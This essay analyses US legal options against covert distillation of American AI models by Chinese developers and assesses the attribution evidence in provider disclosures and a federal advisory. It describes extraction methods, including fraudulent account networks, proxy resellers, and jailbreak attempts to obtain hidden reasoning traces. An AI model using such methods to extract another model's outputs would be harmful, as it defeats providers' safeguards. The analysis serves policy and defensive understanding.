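Suppose a provider tells Commerce that four hundred accounts shared a few payment cards, that one card belonged to an engineer at a Chinese developer, and that the accounts stopped being used a week before the developer released a model. Those specific facts give an official good reason to suspect the developer. The engineer may have been reselling access on the side, but Commerce doesn't have to rule that out. It also doesn't have to show that the developer broke a law, trained on the answers the accounts received, or gained anything from them.

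The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A vote to add a name may not lead to a listing, as with DeepSeek in June 2026.

A listed company can ask the committee in writing to reconsider. Courts offer little help, because Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies for acting without good reason. The clothing manufacturer Esquel sued after Commerce listed one of its Chinese subsidiaries over forced labour in Xinjiang. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court would consider only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal powers, and found that it probably hadn't. This kind of review excludes questions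 of fact, so a developer couldn't use it to argue that the accounts involved weren't its own. The developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States have few constitutional rights.

### Blocking sanctions

Under IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The President then issues an executive order describing whose property the government may freeze, and the Treasury usually decides who fits the description. The President therefore decides much of what the Treasury must later show.

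Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015 and amended several times since, deals with harmful cyber activity from abroad and might already cover distillation. To use its provision on commercial theft, the Treasury would have to connect a foreign party to cyber-enabled activity that poses a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or economic health. It would also have to show a significant misappropriation of trade secrets, economic resources or certain other assets for commercial advantage or private gain.

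Covert distillation fits parts of this order well. Obtaining something under false pretences counts as misappropriation, and a distiller who uses a false account does that. It is less clear what the distiller has misappropriated, since the provider still has its model and in many cases has been paid. The Treasury could reply that the provider's computing power and the model's answers are economic resources, and that the provider would never have sold them to this customer. That seems a reasonable reading, and judges give the executive considerable latitude in sanctions cases, but it stretches an order whose drafters had hackers in mind.

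Just Security accepts that the cyber order might work but prefers a new one, in which the President would declare an emergency over foreign misappropriation of American AI capabilities. The new order could name false accounts and proxy networks, so the Treasury would not have to argue about what counts as an economic resource.

A blocked company can petition the Treasury for removal and can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. In a suit, the court decides whether the Treasury's decision was arbitrary and whether substantial evidence supported it. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if there is more evidence on the other side. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company, so a developer could lose its case without learning which accounts the Treasury attributed to it.

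### Is anything stolen?

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires proof of theft, which neither the Entity List nor a new emergency order would. The Act directs the President to sanction foreign people and companies that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. For a company, the President must impose at least five of the Act's listed penalties, which include blocking sanctions and placement on the Entity List.

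The State Department first used the Act in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of software exploits, and its owner. The case began when an executive at an American defence contractor stole hacking tools from his employer and sold them. The government could easily call this theft because the tools were secret and an insider took them, but distillation is much harder to describe that way.

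Sokhansanj considers which kinds of intellectual property a distiller might take. Copyright can protect a model's software, but the distiller never sees the software. Copyright is unlikely to protect the model's answers, because American law requires a human author and a model isn't one. Some providers' terms also assign whatever rights exist in an answer to the customer who asked for it. A patent protects an invention, such as a training method, but a distiller can learn from a model's answers without using the method that produced the model. The American AI companies haven't alleged patent infringement.

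Trade secret law fits better, but not well. Information qualifies only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A provider keeps its model's weights secret, but the distiller collects the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account.

The best reply is that someone can take a secret by collecting pieces that are each harmless to disclose. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company let the public get free life insurance quotes online from its database of premiums. A competitor had a programmer use a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held that the trade secret claim could go ahead even though each quote was public. Sokhansanj places this case at the outer limit of the law and doubts that it applies to distillation, partly because it involved a proprietary database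 and allegations of copied code.

Another difference is that collecting enough insurance quotes rebuilds a large part of the secret database, while collecting answers from Claude doesn't give you its weights. A provider could argue that its secret is the way the model solves problems rather than the weights, but it would then have to explain how that can be secret when customers regularly watch the model solve problems.

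Federal trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Distillation through an honest account resembles reverse engineering. Using false accounts weakens that defence, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. But the government would also need to prove that the model's answers were secret, and using false accounts to get them doesn't make them so.

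The argument would change if a distiller obtained hidden reasoning traces. The provider takes deliberate steps to withhold them, so an ordinary customer can't get them by paying, and they are valuable to competitors as training data. Someone who gets them with a jailbreak has used a trick to get past the provider's protection. Sokhansanj says the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private traces or word-by-word probabilities.

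In September and October the American agencies and Anthropic accused distillers of extracting traces, but the government would still have to show that the distillers obtained the hidden traces themselves. Some services display a summary of the hidden trace, and any model will write out an explanation if a customer asks for one. A student model can learn from either without obtaining the hidden trace. The Act would become a serious option if investigators found the actual traces in a Chinese company's training data. Without that evidence, Just Security seems right to rank the Act below tools that don't depend on a trade secret.

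### Getting round a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows the government to prosecute a distiller without deciding who owns the model's answers. The Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. A violation is hard to prove because a distiller usually logs in with a username, a password and a paid subscription.

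The leading case concerns a police sergeant in Georgia, Nathan Van Buren, who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department allowed him to use the database, but only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up licence plates, whatever his reason. The Court's test was whether a person can or cannot access a computer system, or a particular area within it.

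The student in Utrecht has broken a contract but probably hasn't committed a computer crime, because her provider lets her ask questions and objects only to what she does with the answers. A developer that returns under another name after the provider has closed its accounts is in a different position, because it has evaded a block on its own access. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get at protected records. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is even closer. Facebook told a company to stay out and blocked its IP address, the company switched addresses and carried on, and an appeals court held that it had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

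A developer in Beijing who gives a false location when opening its first account falls somewhere in between. The provider has never banned this developer by name, and it did issue the account, but only because the developer lied about the location that would have disqualified it. The Supreme Court left open whether a restriction that exists only in a contract or policy can count as a gate. A provider that checks customers' identities and blocks Chinese internet addresses therefore has a better case than one that only writes "not available in China" in its terms.

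A criminal case would also require much stronger evidence, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who sent the queries. Just Security points out that charges against people in China are hard to enforce. An indictment would put detailed allegations on the public record, but nobody would test them if the defendants never came to an American court.

### The Pentagon's list and the Xiaomi case

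The Defense Department keeps a list of Chinese military companies under section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. Listing leads to restrictions on Pentagon procurement, which began to take effect in 2026, and damages a company's reputation with investors and customers. The Department must show that the company operates in the United States and either belongs to the Chinese military or contributes to China's defence industry in one of several ways that the law defines. Distillation is not part of this test, so proof that a company distilled an American model is neither necessary nor sufficient to list it.

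In December 2025 some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek. Research by the Jamestown Foundation, cited by Just Security, documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts are relevant evidence, but they don't by themselves show that DeepSeek helped the military, because it publishes its weights and contractors can build on them without its involvement. The government would have a stronger case if it relied on direct support, which American officials say DeepSeek has willingly given.

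The Pentagon has lost in court before over thin evidence. In January 2021 it declared the phone maker Xiaomi a military company under an earlier law, mainly citing Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and a state award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for his contribution to Chinese socialism. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, a federal judge in Washington noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The judge found that the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence and suspended the restrictions in March. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

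Xiaomi could win because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to the Pentagon's list. If Commerce had put Xiaomi on the Entity List for the same two reasons, the judge could not have asked whether substantial evidence supported them.

Companies have found it harder to repeat Xiaomi's success under the newer law, which has a broader definition. The drone maker DJI lost in the same court in 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's claims as unsupported, including the claim that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned DJI, but upheld the listing because other evidence tied the company to China's defence industry.

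### Lawful but unproved

The DJI ruling illustrates a problem that would be worse with distillation. A judge who upholds a designation finds that the government had enough evidence to act, not that the company did what the government alleges. Under the Entity List's standard, Commerce could be wrong about a developer and still have acted lawfully if the facts it had at the time gave it reasonable cause.

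If the evidence is also secret, outsiders can't judge it for themselves. A second article in Just Security, which strongly favours action, concedes that Entity List and IEEPA designations rest on undisclosed records and describes them as "legally durable" but potentially "publicly opaque". Intelligence agencies have good reason not to reveal whose messages they read, and providers have good reason not to show distillers how they were caught. But China's commerce ministry says the American charges lack evidence, and a designation would not answer that complaint, because the government would be backing its own accusation without publishing the evidence.

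In June, the administration decided for diplomatic reasons not to list DeepSeek. Neither that decision nor a listing would establish whether the company had done anything wrong.

### What the bills would change

Both bills would create a public process for deciding who has carried out an extraction attack. Most of the early steps are the same, but the consequences differ.

| Step | House bill | Senate bill |
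|---|---|---|
| Assessment of who has carried out attacks | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Report to Congress | Within 210 days, with annual updates for three years | The same |
| Public list of attackers | Required | Required |
| Entity List | The review committee votes on whether to add them | Commerce "shall add" them |
| Blocking sanctions | The President "may" impose them | The President "shall" impose them |
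| How to avoid sanctions | The committee or the President declines to act | The President waives them |

Under the U.S. Senate bill, naming a company triggers sanctions, which the President can waive only after certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest and explaining why. That requirement is a modest obstacle, but officials who want only to warn a company may prefer not to name it at all. The House bill would let them name a company and then decide what to do about it.

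The U.S. House bill, as introduced, requires the committee to vote only on companies that officials catch attacking after the initial assessment is complete. The assessment may take 180 days and the vote is due by day 210, so the required vote might cover as little as a month of new attacks. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could appear in the assessment for everything they allegedly did in 2025 and 2026 and still escape that vote, which the drafters can hardly have intended. The committee could still list them under its existing powers, and the President could block them.

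Both bills rely on IEEPA for blocking sanctions, but neither contains the clause, common in sanctions laws, that lets the President skip declaring an emergency. The President might therefore need to declare one first. This matters little in the House bill, where the sanctions are optional, but in the Senate bill a mandatory sanction may depend on a declaration that the bill doesn't require.

The penalties also come from IEEPA. They include a civil fine of $250,000 (more after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to twenty years in prison for wilful violations. They apply to breaking the sanctions, so an American cloud company that rented servers to a blocked developer could face them. Neither bill sets a fine or prison term for distillation itself.

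Neither bill sets a standard of proof for the assessment or gives a company the right to see the evidence, answer it before publication or ask to be removed from the list of attackers. A company placed on the Entity List or whose property was blocked could use the existing procedures for those sanctions. A company could probably also challenge its inclusion on the list of attackers in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Xiaomi did with the Pentagon's list.

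The report to Congress must be unclassified, though officials may attach a classified annex. The report and the public list might give outsiders a record of some of the government's hidden work, as Just Security expects, but both bills forbid officials to disclose a model owner's confidential information in the list without the owner's permission. The best evidence of distillation will often be the owner's account records, so the company that makes the accusation could keep the main evidence for it out of public view.

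Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, expects designations to rest largely on what AI companies disclose, without independent verification, and wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each one. This is sensible, because readers could at least tell a case built on payment records from one built on the timing of a product launch. A summary could state that employees of the named company registered the accounts, or that investigators traced payments to it, without revealing how anyone found out.

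### The position in December 2026

Both bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their supporters' best hope has been the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore attracts proposals that might not pass alone. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to include the House distillation bill in that bill, along with several bills on chips.

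The chip bills have made more progress. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that three of them were due to go into the Senate's defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the final package. Scott is also one of the four sponsors of the Senate's distillation bill, so he is unlikely to be blocking it.

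The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December, but its announcement did not list the contents. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that the text was more than 4,000 pages long and that the House could vote within days, and they described three chip-related measures. It is unconfirmed whether the text also contains sanctions for distillation. Even if it does, they would take months. If the President signed the bill on 31 December and it kept the timetable of the separate bills, the first assessment would be due on 29 June 2027 and the Entity List decisions a month later.

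No public record shows that the government has sanctioned anyone for distillation under its existing powers either. On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill and the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List.

The government's new restrictions of November 2026 concerned chips, but they are easy to mistake for distillation sanctions because they hit some of the same companies as new defences against distillation introduced that month. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the tighter blocks on distillation to OpenAI and Anthropic, which need no legal finding to close an account. The Entity List can cause similar confusion because it includes companies listed for very different reasons. If Commerce lists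 a Chinese AI company for obtaining restricted processors, its finding does not establish whether the company distilled anything.

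## Evidence from accounts and traffic

To show that a company trained its model on Claude's answers, an investigator has to establish that someone coordinated the queries, that the company was behind them, that it kept the answers, and that it used them to train a model. Each of these can be true without the next. For example, a reseller may coordinate thousands of accounts for customers who only want help with homework, and a developer may collect a million answers but delete them after finding them useless.

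| What the investigator must establish | What the provider's logs can contribute | What else could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone coordinated the queries | Shared payment cards, matching schedules, near-identical prompts | Usually the logs are enough |
| A particular company was behind them | Employees' names, company network addresses | Payment records, intercepted messages, a reseller's customer list |
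| The company kept the answers | Little, unless the answers come back in later queries | Seized servers, contracts with data sellers, an insider |
| The company trained a model on them | Little, unless it used the provider's model to do the work | Training records, an insider |

A provider sees every prompt and every answer, so its logs are good evidence of what somebody took. They normally contain nothing about how that person used the answers. But AI developers now use AI for much of their own work, and a distiller who asks Claude to write the training software leaves a description of the project in Anthropic's logs.

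How much the government needs to prove depends on what it wants to do. Neither the Entity List nor the two bills require proof that any training took place, but supporting the public charge that Moonshot AI distilled Fable to build Kimi K3 requires proof of all four facts.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one prompt and the answer to it.)

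| Company | Exchanges | What the queries sought | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

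MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. Anthropic says it compared IP addresses and request metadata (technical information sent with a prompt, such as details of the software that sent it), and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It claims "high confidence" in all three attributions.

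Anthropic's evidence that the DeepSeek accounts were coordinated sounds strong, because they shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and kept to the same timetable. Metadata that leads to named researchers is about the best evidence of identity a provider could find in its own records, but Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the names, so nobody outside can judge how firm the match is. The prompts are weaker evidence. Some asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which a Chinese developer has reason to want and an American one mostly doesn't. That points to a Chinese developer, but not to DeepSeek in particular.

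The match to senior staff at Moonshot AI suggests that those people were using Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. The match alone does not show that they controlled the hundreds of accounts behind 3.4 million exchanges. Anthropic would also need evidence linking the staff's requests to all the others, which it may well have but has not described.

The case against MiniMax rests partly on timing, which is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running and released a new Claude model before it ended. Within 24 hours, nearly half the campaign's traffic had moved to the new model. Some ordinary customers also switch quickly, but thousands of unrelated customers would not normally switch together on that scale, which suggests that a single party controlled the traffic.

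The evidence that anyone kept the answers or trained on them was weaker. Anthropic relied mainly on what the prompts asked for. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and write out the reasoning behind finished replies. It is hard to see why an AI developer would want so many of these outputs except to train a model, but this is evidence of purpose and does not show that the training happened.

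Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary when examined separately. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is not evidence of distillation, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of linked accounts are hard to explain innocently.

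### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to The News, OpenAI wrote that it had observed users of accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions and using third-party routers that hid where their requests came from. OpenAI wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

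Code written for distillation is much better evidence of purpose than a pattern of queries. The value of that evidence depends on how OpenAI learned of the code. If DeepSeek's engineers had a GPT model help them write it, OpenAI could have read it in its own logs. Otherwise OpenAI would have needed an informant, a leaked file or help from another company.

Just Security treats the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. That is reasonable for DeepSeek, since two companies with separate logs blamed the same developer. The memo provides less support for Anthropic's claims about Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which sent nearly all the traffic Anthropic had counted. The two companies' findings may also be less independent than they seem, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and drew on some of their observations. If one company tells another which addresses to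 watch, the second company's finding partly repeats the first's.

Google's disclosure does not support the charges against China, although it is often cited as evidence for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It attributes such attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally" and names no company or country in its account of them.

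In written testimony to the House select committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless said that Google had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. The cybersecurity writer Uren made the same claim in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Google also describes attackers who use "legitimate API access", so some of what it counts as an attack may not be covert.

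### Logs that reach further

Anthropic's later disclosures contain larger numbers and, more usefully, different kinds of evidence. In June 2026 it wrote to lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

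The same report accuses Z.AI of capturing Claude's reasoning traces and sending them back to Claude to be cleaned up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges over ten days in June. This goes beyond anything in the February disclosure, because an answer that is sent back, even minutes later, must have been kept by someone. If the returned text matches hidden traces in Anthropic's records, the government would have something close to the trade secret evidence that the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act seems to require.

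Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, even used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If that is right, Anthropic's logs cover everything from collecting the answers to training on them. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, which may be the basis for Anthropic's statement that the answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

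Some of the large totals are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Over one period of ten days, Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests in this way, through a network of 5,380 accounts. It kept "at least a portion" of the exchanges for training. The number of exchanges is therefore not the number of training examples, and the difference could be large. (Selling customers Claude under the name of Kimi would be a fraud on the customers even if Moonshot AI had trained on none of it.)

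Relayed requests are also harder to spot. They come from real people with unrelated problems, so they lack the repetition that exposed the earlier campaigns.

### The joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September 2026. They accuse six companies, and their list only partly overlaps with Anthropic's.

| Company | Anthropic's report of September 2026 | The three agencies |
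|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | Distilled American models from mid-2025 or earlier, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Distilled American models from late 2024 or earlier, for R1 and V3 |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 | Distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |
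| MiniMax | Runs a reseller through a shell company | Distilled Claude and Gemini for its M2 model in late 2025 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 | No accusation |
| SenseTime | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges | No accusation |
| StepFun | No accusation | Distilled Claude and GPT for its Step 4 model, late 2025 to early 2026 |

The agencies say that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens in "millions" of exchanges. If Anthropic's account of Alibaba alone is right, "millions" is a modest description. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. This inference is weak because a large number of queries shows that a company wanted the answers badly, but does not show what share of the finished model came from them.

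The U.S. agencies make a cautious claim about the Chinese government, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of between 55 and 80 per cent, and awareness is much weaker than direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a stronger claim, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. Awareness would be easy to establish for the period after February 2026, because Anthropic had by then published its accusations and officials in Beijing could read them.

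The agencies' lists of models are their most specific claims, and outsiders can check them against release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Early enough for the original R1? | Released by mid-2025? |
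|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Just about |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact product names. At least eight of the twelve models appeared after the original R1, and three appeared after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled them.

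The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 too, since DeepSeek kept using both names for updated models, including a new R1 in May 2025 and a series of V3 models that ran to the end of that year. The May version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7, and the last V3 models on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but then the stated period would be wrong.

Even on this reading, the list offers little support for the original accusation that DeepSeek built the January 2025 version of R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. The entries that clearly predate that version are ordinary versions of GPT-4, which do not produce reasoning traces. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model at that time.

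The list for Moonshot AI has similar problems. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the campaign the agencies describe. They may mean GPT-3.5. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. They also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work, which is not distillation.

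The strangest entry on the Moonshot AI list is gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released it as an open-weight model in August 2025, so training on its answers is ordinary distillation, which neither bill would cover.

This entry may still be a clue to the agencies' sources. Moonshot AI could run gpt-oss-20b on its own machines without OpenAI having any record of it. If the entry is accurate, the agencies probably didn't learn of this use from OpenAI's logs, but perhaps from a reseller, a cloud company or Moonshot AI's internal files. Internal files would be far better evidence than anything a provider has. But someone may simply have compiled the list carelessly.

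These errors do not show that the companies are innocent. The advisory is meant mainly to warn American companies and recommend defences, and agencies rarely publish their proof in such warnings. But a lawyer for DeepSeek would cite the release dates first in any reply, and several mistakes in the publicly checkable claims give readers less reason to trust those that only the agencies can check.

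The advisory also does not always provide a second independent source. SecureWorld reports that the agencies describe MiniMax moving its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and that they refer to industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic had disclosed both details in February, and the agencies may have confirmed them independently or only repeated them. The agencies also describe StepFun as spreading sessions across a pool of employees' accounts, which Anthropic had not reported, but StepFun has the fewest accusers of the companies named.

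### How resellers weaken attribution

Most of the accused companies reached American models at least partly through resellers' proxy networks, which the agencies call "transfer stations". The reseller's server forwards each customer's request through one of the reseller's own accounts and passes the answer back, so the provider sees only the reseller's address and account.

Thousands of false accounts with shared payment details and rotating addresses may show only that somebody runs a transfer station, not that anyone is distilling a model. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that the White House and Anthropic are wrong to describe these networks as tools of a few Chinese AI developers. Transfer stations serve a much larger group of professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay about a tenth of the official price. Nearly all of these users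 break Anthropic's rules, but most of them just want to use Claude.

Distillation queries are also harder to identify when they are mixed with other people's requests. Suppose a developer sends a million queries through 20,000 accounts, about the size of one network Anthropic found. If each account carries 50 of these queries and 650 requests from other people, the developer's queries make up about 7% of its traffic. An analyst who studies the accounts one at a time will see mostly requests from students and programmers. The analyst has to sort individual requests across accounts and work out which belong together.

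Several developers may also use the same network. Anthropic found that some accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An official who attributed all of the network's traffic to Alibaba would blame it for its competitors' requests. Anthropic evidently knows about the problem, but the accuracy of its figure of 151 million depends on how well it separated the developers' requests.

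Purchased conversation logs are harder to trace to the company that trains on them, because that company never sends a query. The reseller saves what its customers ask and what Claude replies, then sells the transcripts. Uren calls these logs a by-product of the grey market. In May 2026 Qian wrote that Chinese developers believed such sales were happening, but that systematic harvesting remained unverified. Anthropic reported in September that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Those exchanges would look like normal use in the provider's logs, because they came from ordinary people doing their work.

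A developer that buys from a reseller can't be sure which model it is learning from. Qian cites an audit by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, who tested 17 resellers and found that many secretly substituted other models. One reseller's "Gemini 2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored about 84%. A Chinese developer that pays for Claude transcripts may therefore receive the output of a cheaper model, possibly a Chinese one. A signed contract for "Claude data" would prove that the developer wanted to train on Claude's output, but not that it did so.

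Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax built it to harvest exchanges. That may be true, but reselling American models in China is profitable in itself, and a company hiding its ownership of a reseller would naturally avoid selling its own models there.

### False alarms

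Distillers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 950 distiller accounts and 49,995 innocent ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged accounts belongs to a distiller.

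In terms of odds, the calculation is short:

odds after the flag = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

Before an account is flagged, the odds that it belongs to a distiller are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 190 times as likely for a distiller's account as for any other (0.95/0.005), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 53. The odds remain low despite the detector's accuracy because so few accounts belong to distillers.

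Evidence of coordination can greatly raise the odds that a flagged account is a distiller. Suppose 80% of flagged distillers share a payment card and a timetable with at least fifty other accounts, but only one in a thousand flagged innocent accounts do. Finding this pattern in a flagged account then raises the odds by another factor of 800, to about 15 to 1.

| Accounts | Distillers | Others | Share that are distillers |
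|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Flagged and coordinated, if 0.1% of innocent flagged accounts look coordinated | 760 | 50 | 94% |
| Flagged and coordinated, if 2% do | 760 | 1,000 | 43% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the share of innocent flagged accounts that look coordinated. If that share is 2%, more than half of the remaining suspects are innocent. Innocent accounts can look coordinated because customers of a transfer station share cards and timetables without planning to, and the staff of a large company may too. Only the provider can measure this share, and a claim of "high confidence" means little to an outsider who doesn't know it. The second test also adds nothing if the detector already used shared cards to raise the flag.

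All these figures are invented, and no serious investigator would accuse a company based on an automatic flag alone. Once an analyst has found a coordinated group, names in the metadata or payments from a company's bank account can raise the odds far more than further analysis of the traffic. The example mainly shows that large totals can mislead, since a provider that announces 50,000 suspicious accounts may have found fewer than a thousand distillers.

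The harm from mistaking a customer for a distiller depends on the action taken against them. SecureWorld reports that the three agencies advise providers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. An innocent customer who discovered this would be annoyed, but a company wrongly placed under blocking sanctions could lose its bank accounts.

### The accusers' interests and their secrecy

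Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and would gain if Washington made those companies' models harder to sell. Anthropic also has a policy position to defend, since it supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that China's rapid progress did not show that the controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on extraction from American models. In its June letter it suggested that the government penalise Chinese developers, and noted that Alibaba has shares listed in New York. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) similarly calls Google's report a self-assessment that "frames the company as the victim and the hero".

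This is a good reason to check the evidence but a poor reason to dismiss it. A false accusation against a large listed company would carry real legal risk. Some of Anthropic's disclosures are also embarrassing. By its own account, it served more than 151 million exchanges to a company it bans, and distillers defeated the protection on its hidden reasoning. A company inventing a story to impress customers would probably not include these details. I am more suspicious of the flattering ones, such as the claim that Z.AI gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and turned to a rival's model that Z.AI's employees thought was less well protected.

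Providers have good reason to fear showing distillers how they were caught. Qian describes specialists in the reseller trade who study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects them. The logs also contain other people's confidential information. According to Anthropic, the exchanges that Chinese developers relayed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users.

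Anthropic ended its February post by saying that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the post contains only conclusions, a short description of the kinds of evidence behind them, and one approximate example of a prompt. Readers have reason to take the charge seriously, but they can't test it with the information in the post.

### What an independent check would need

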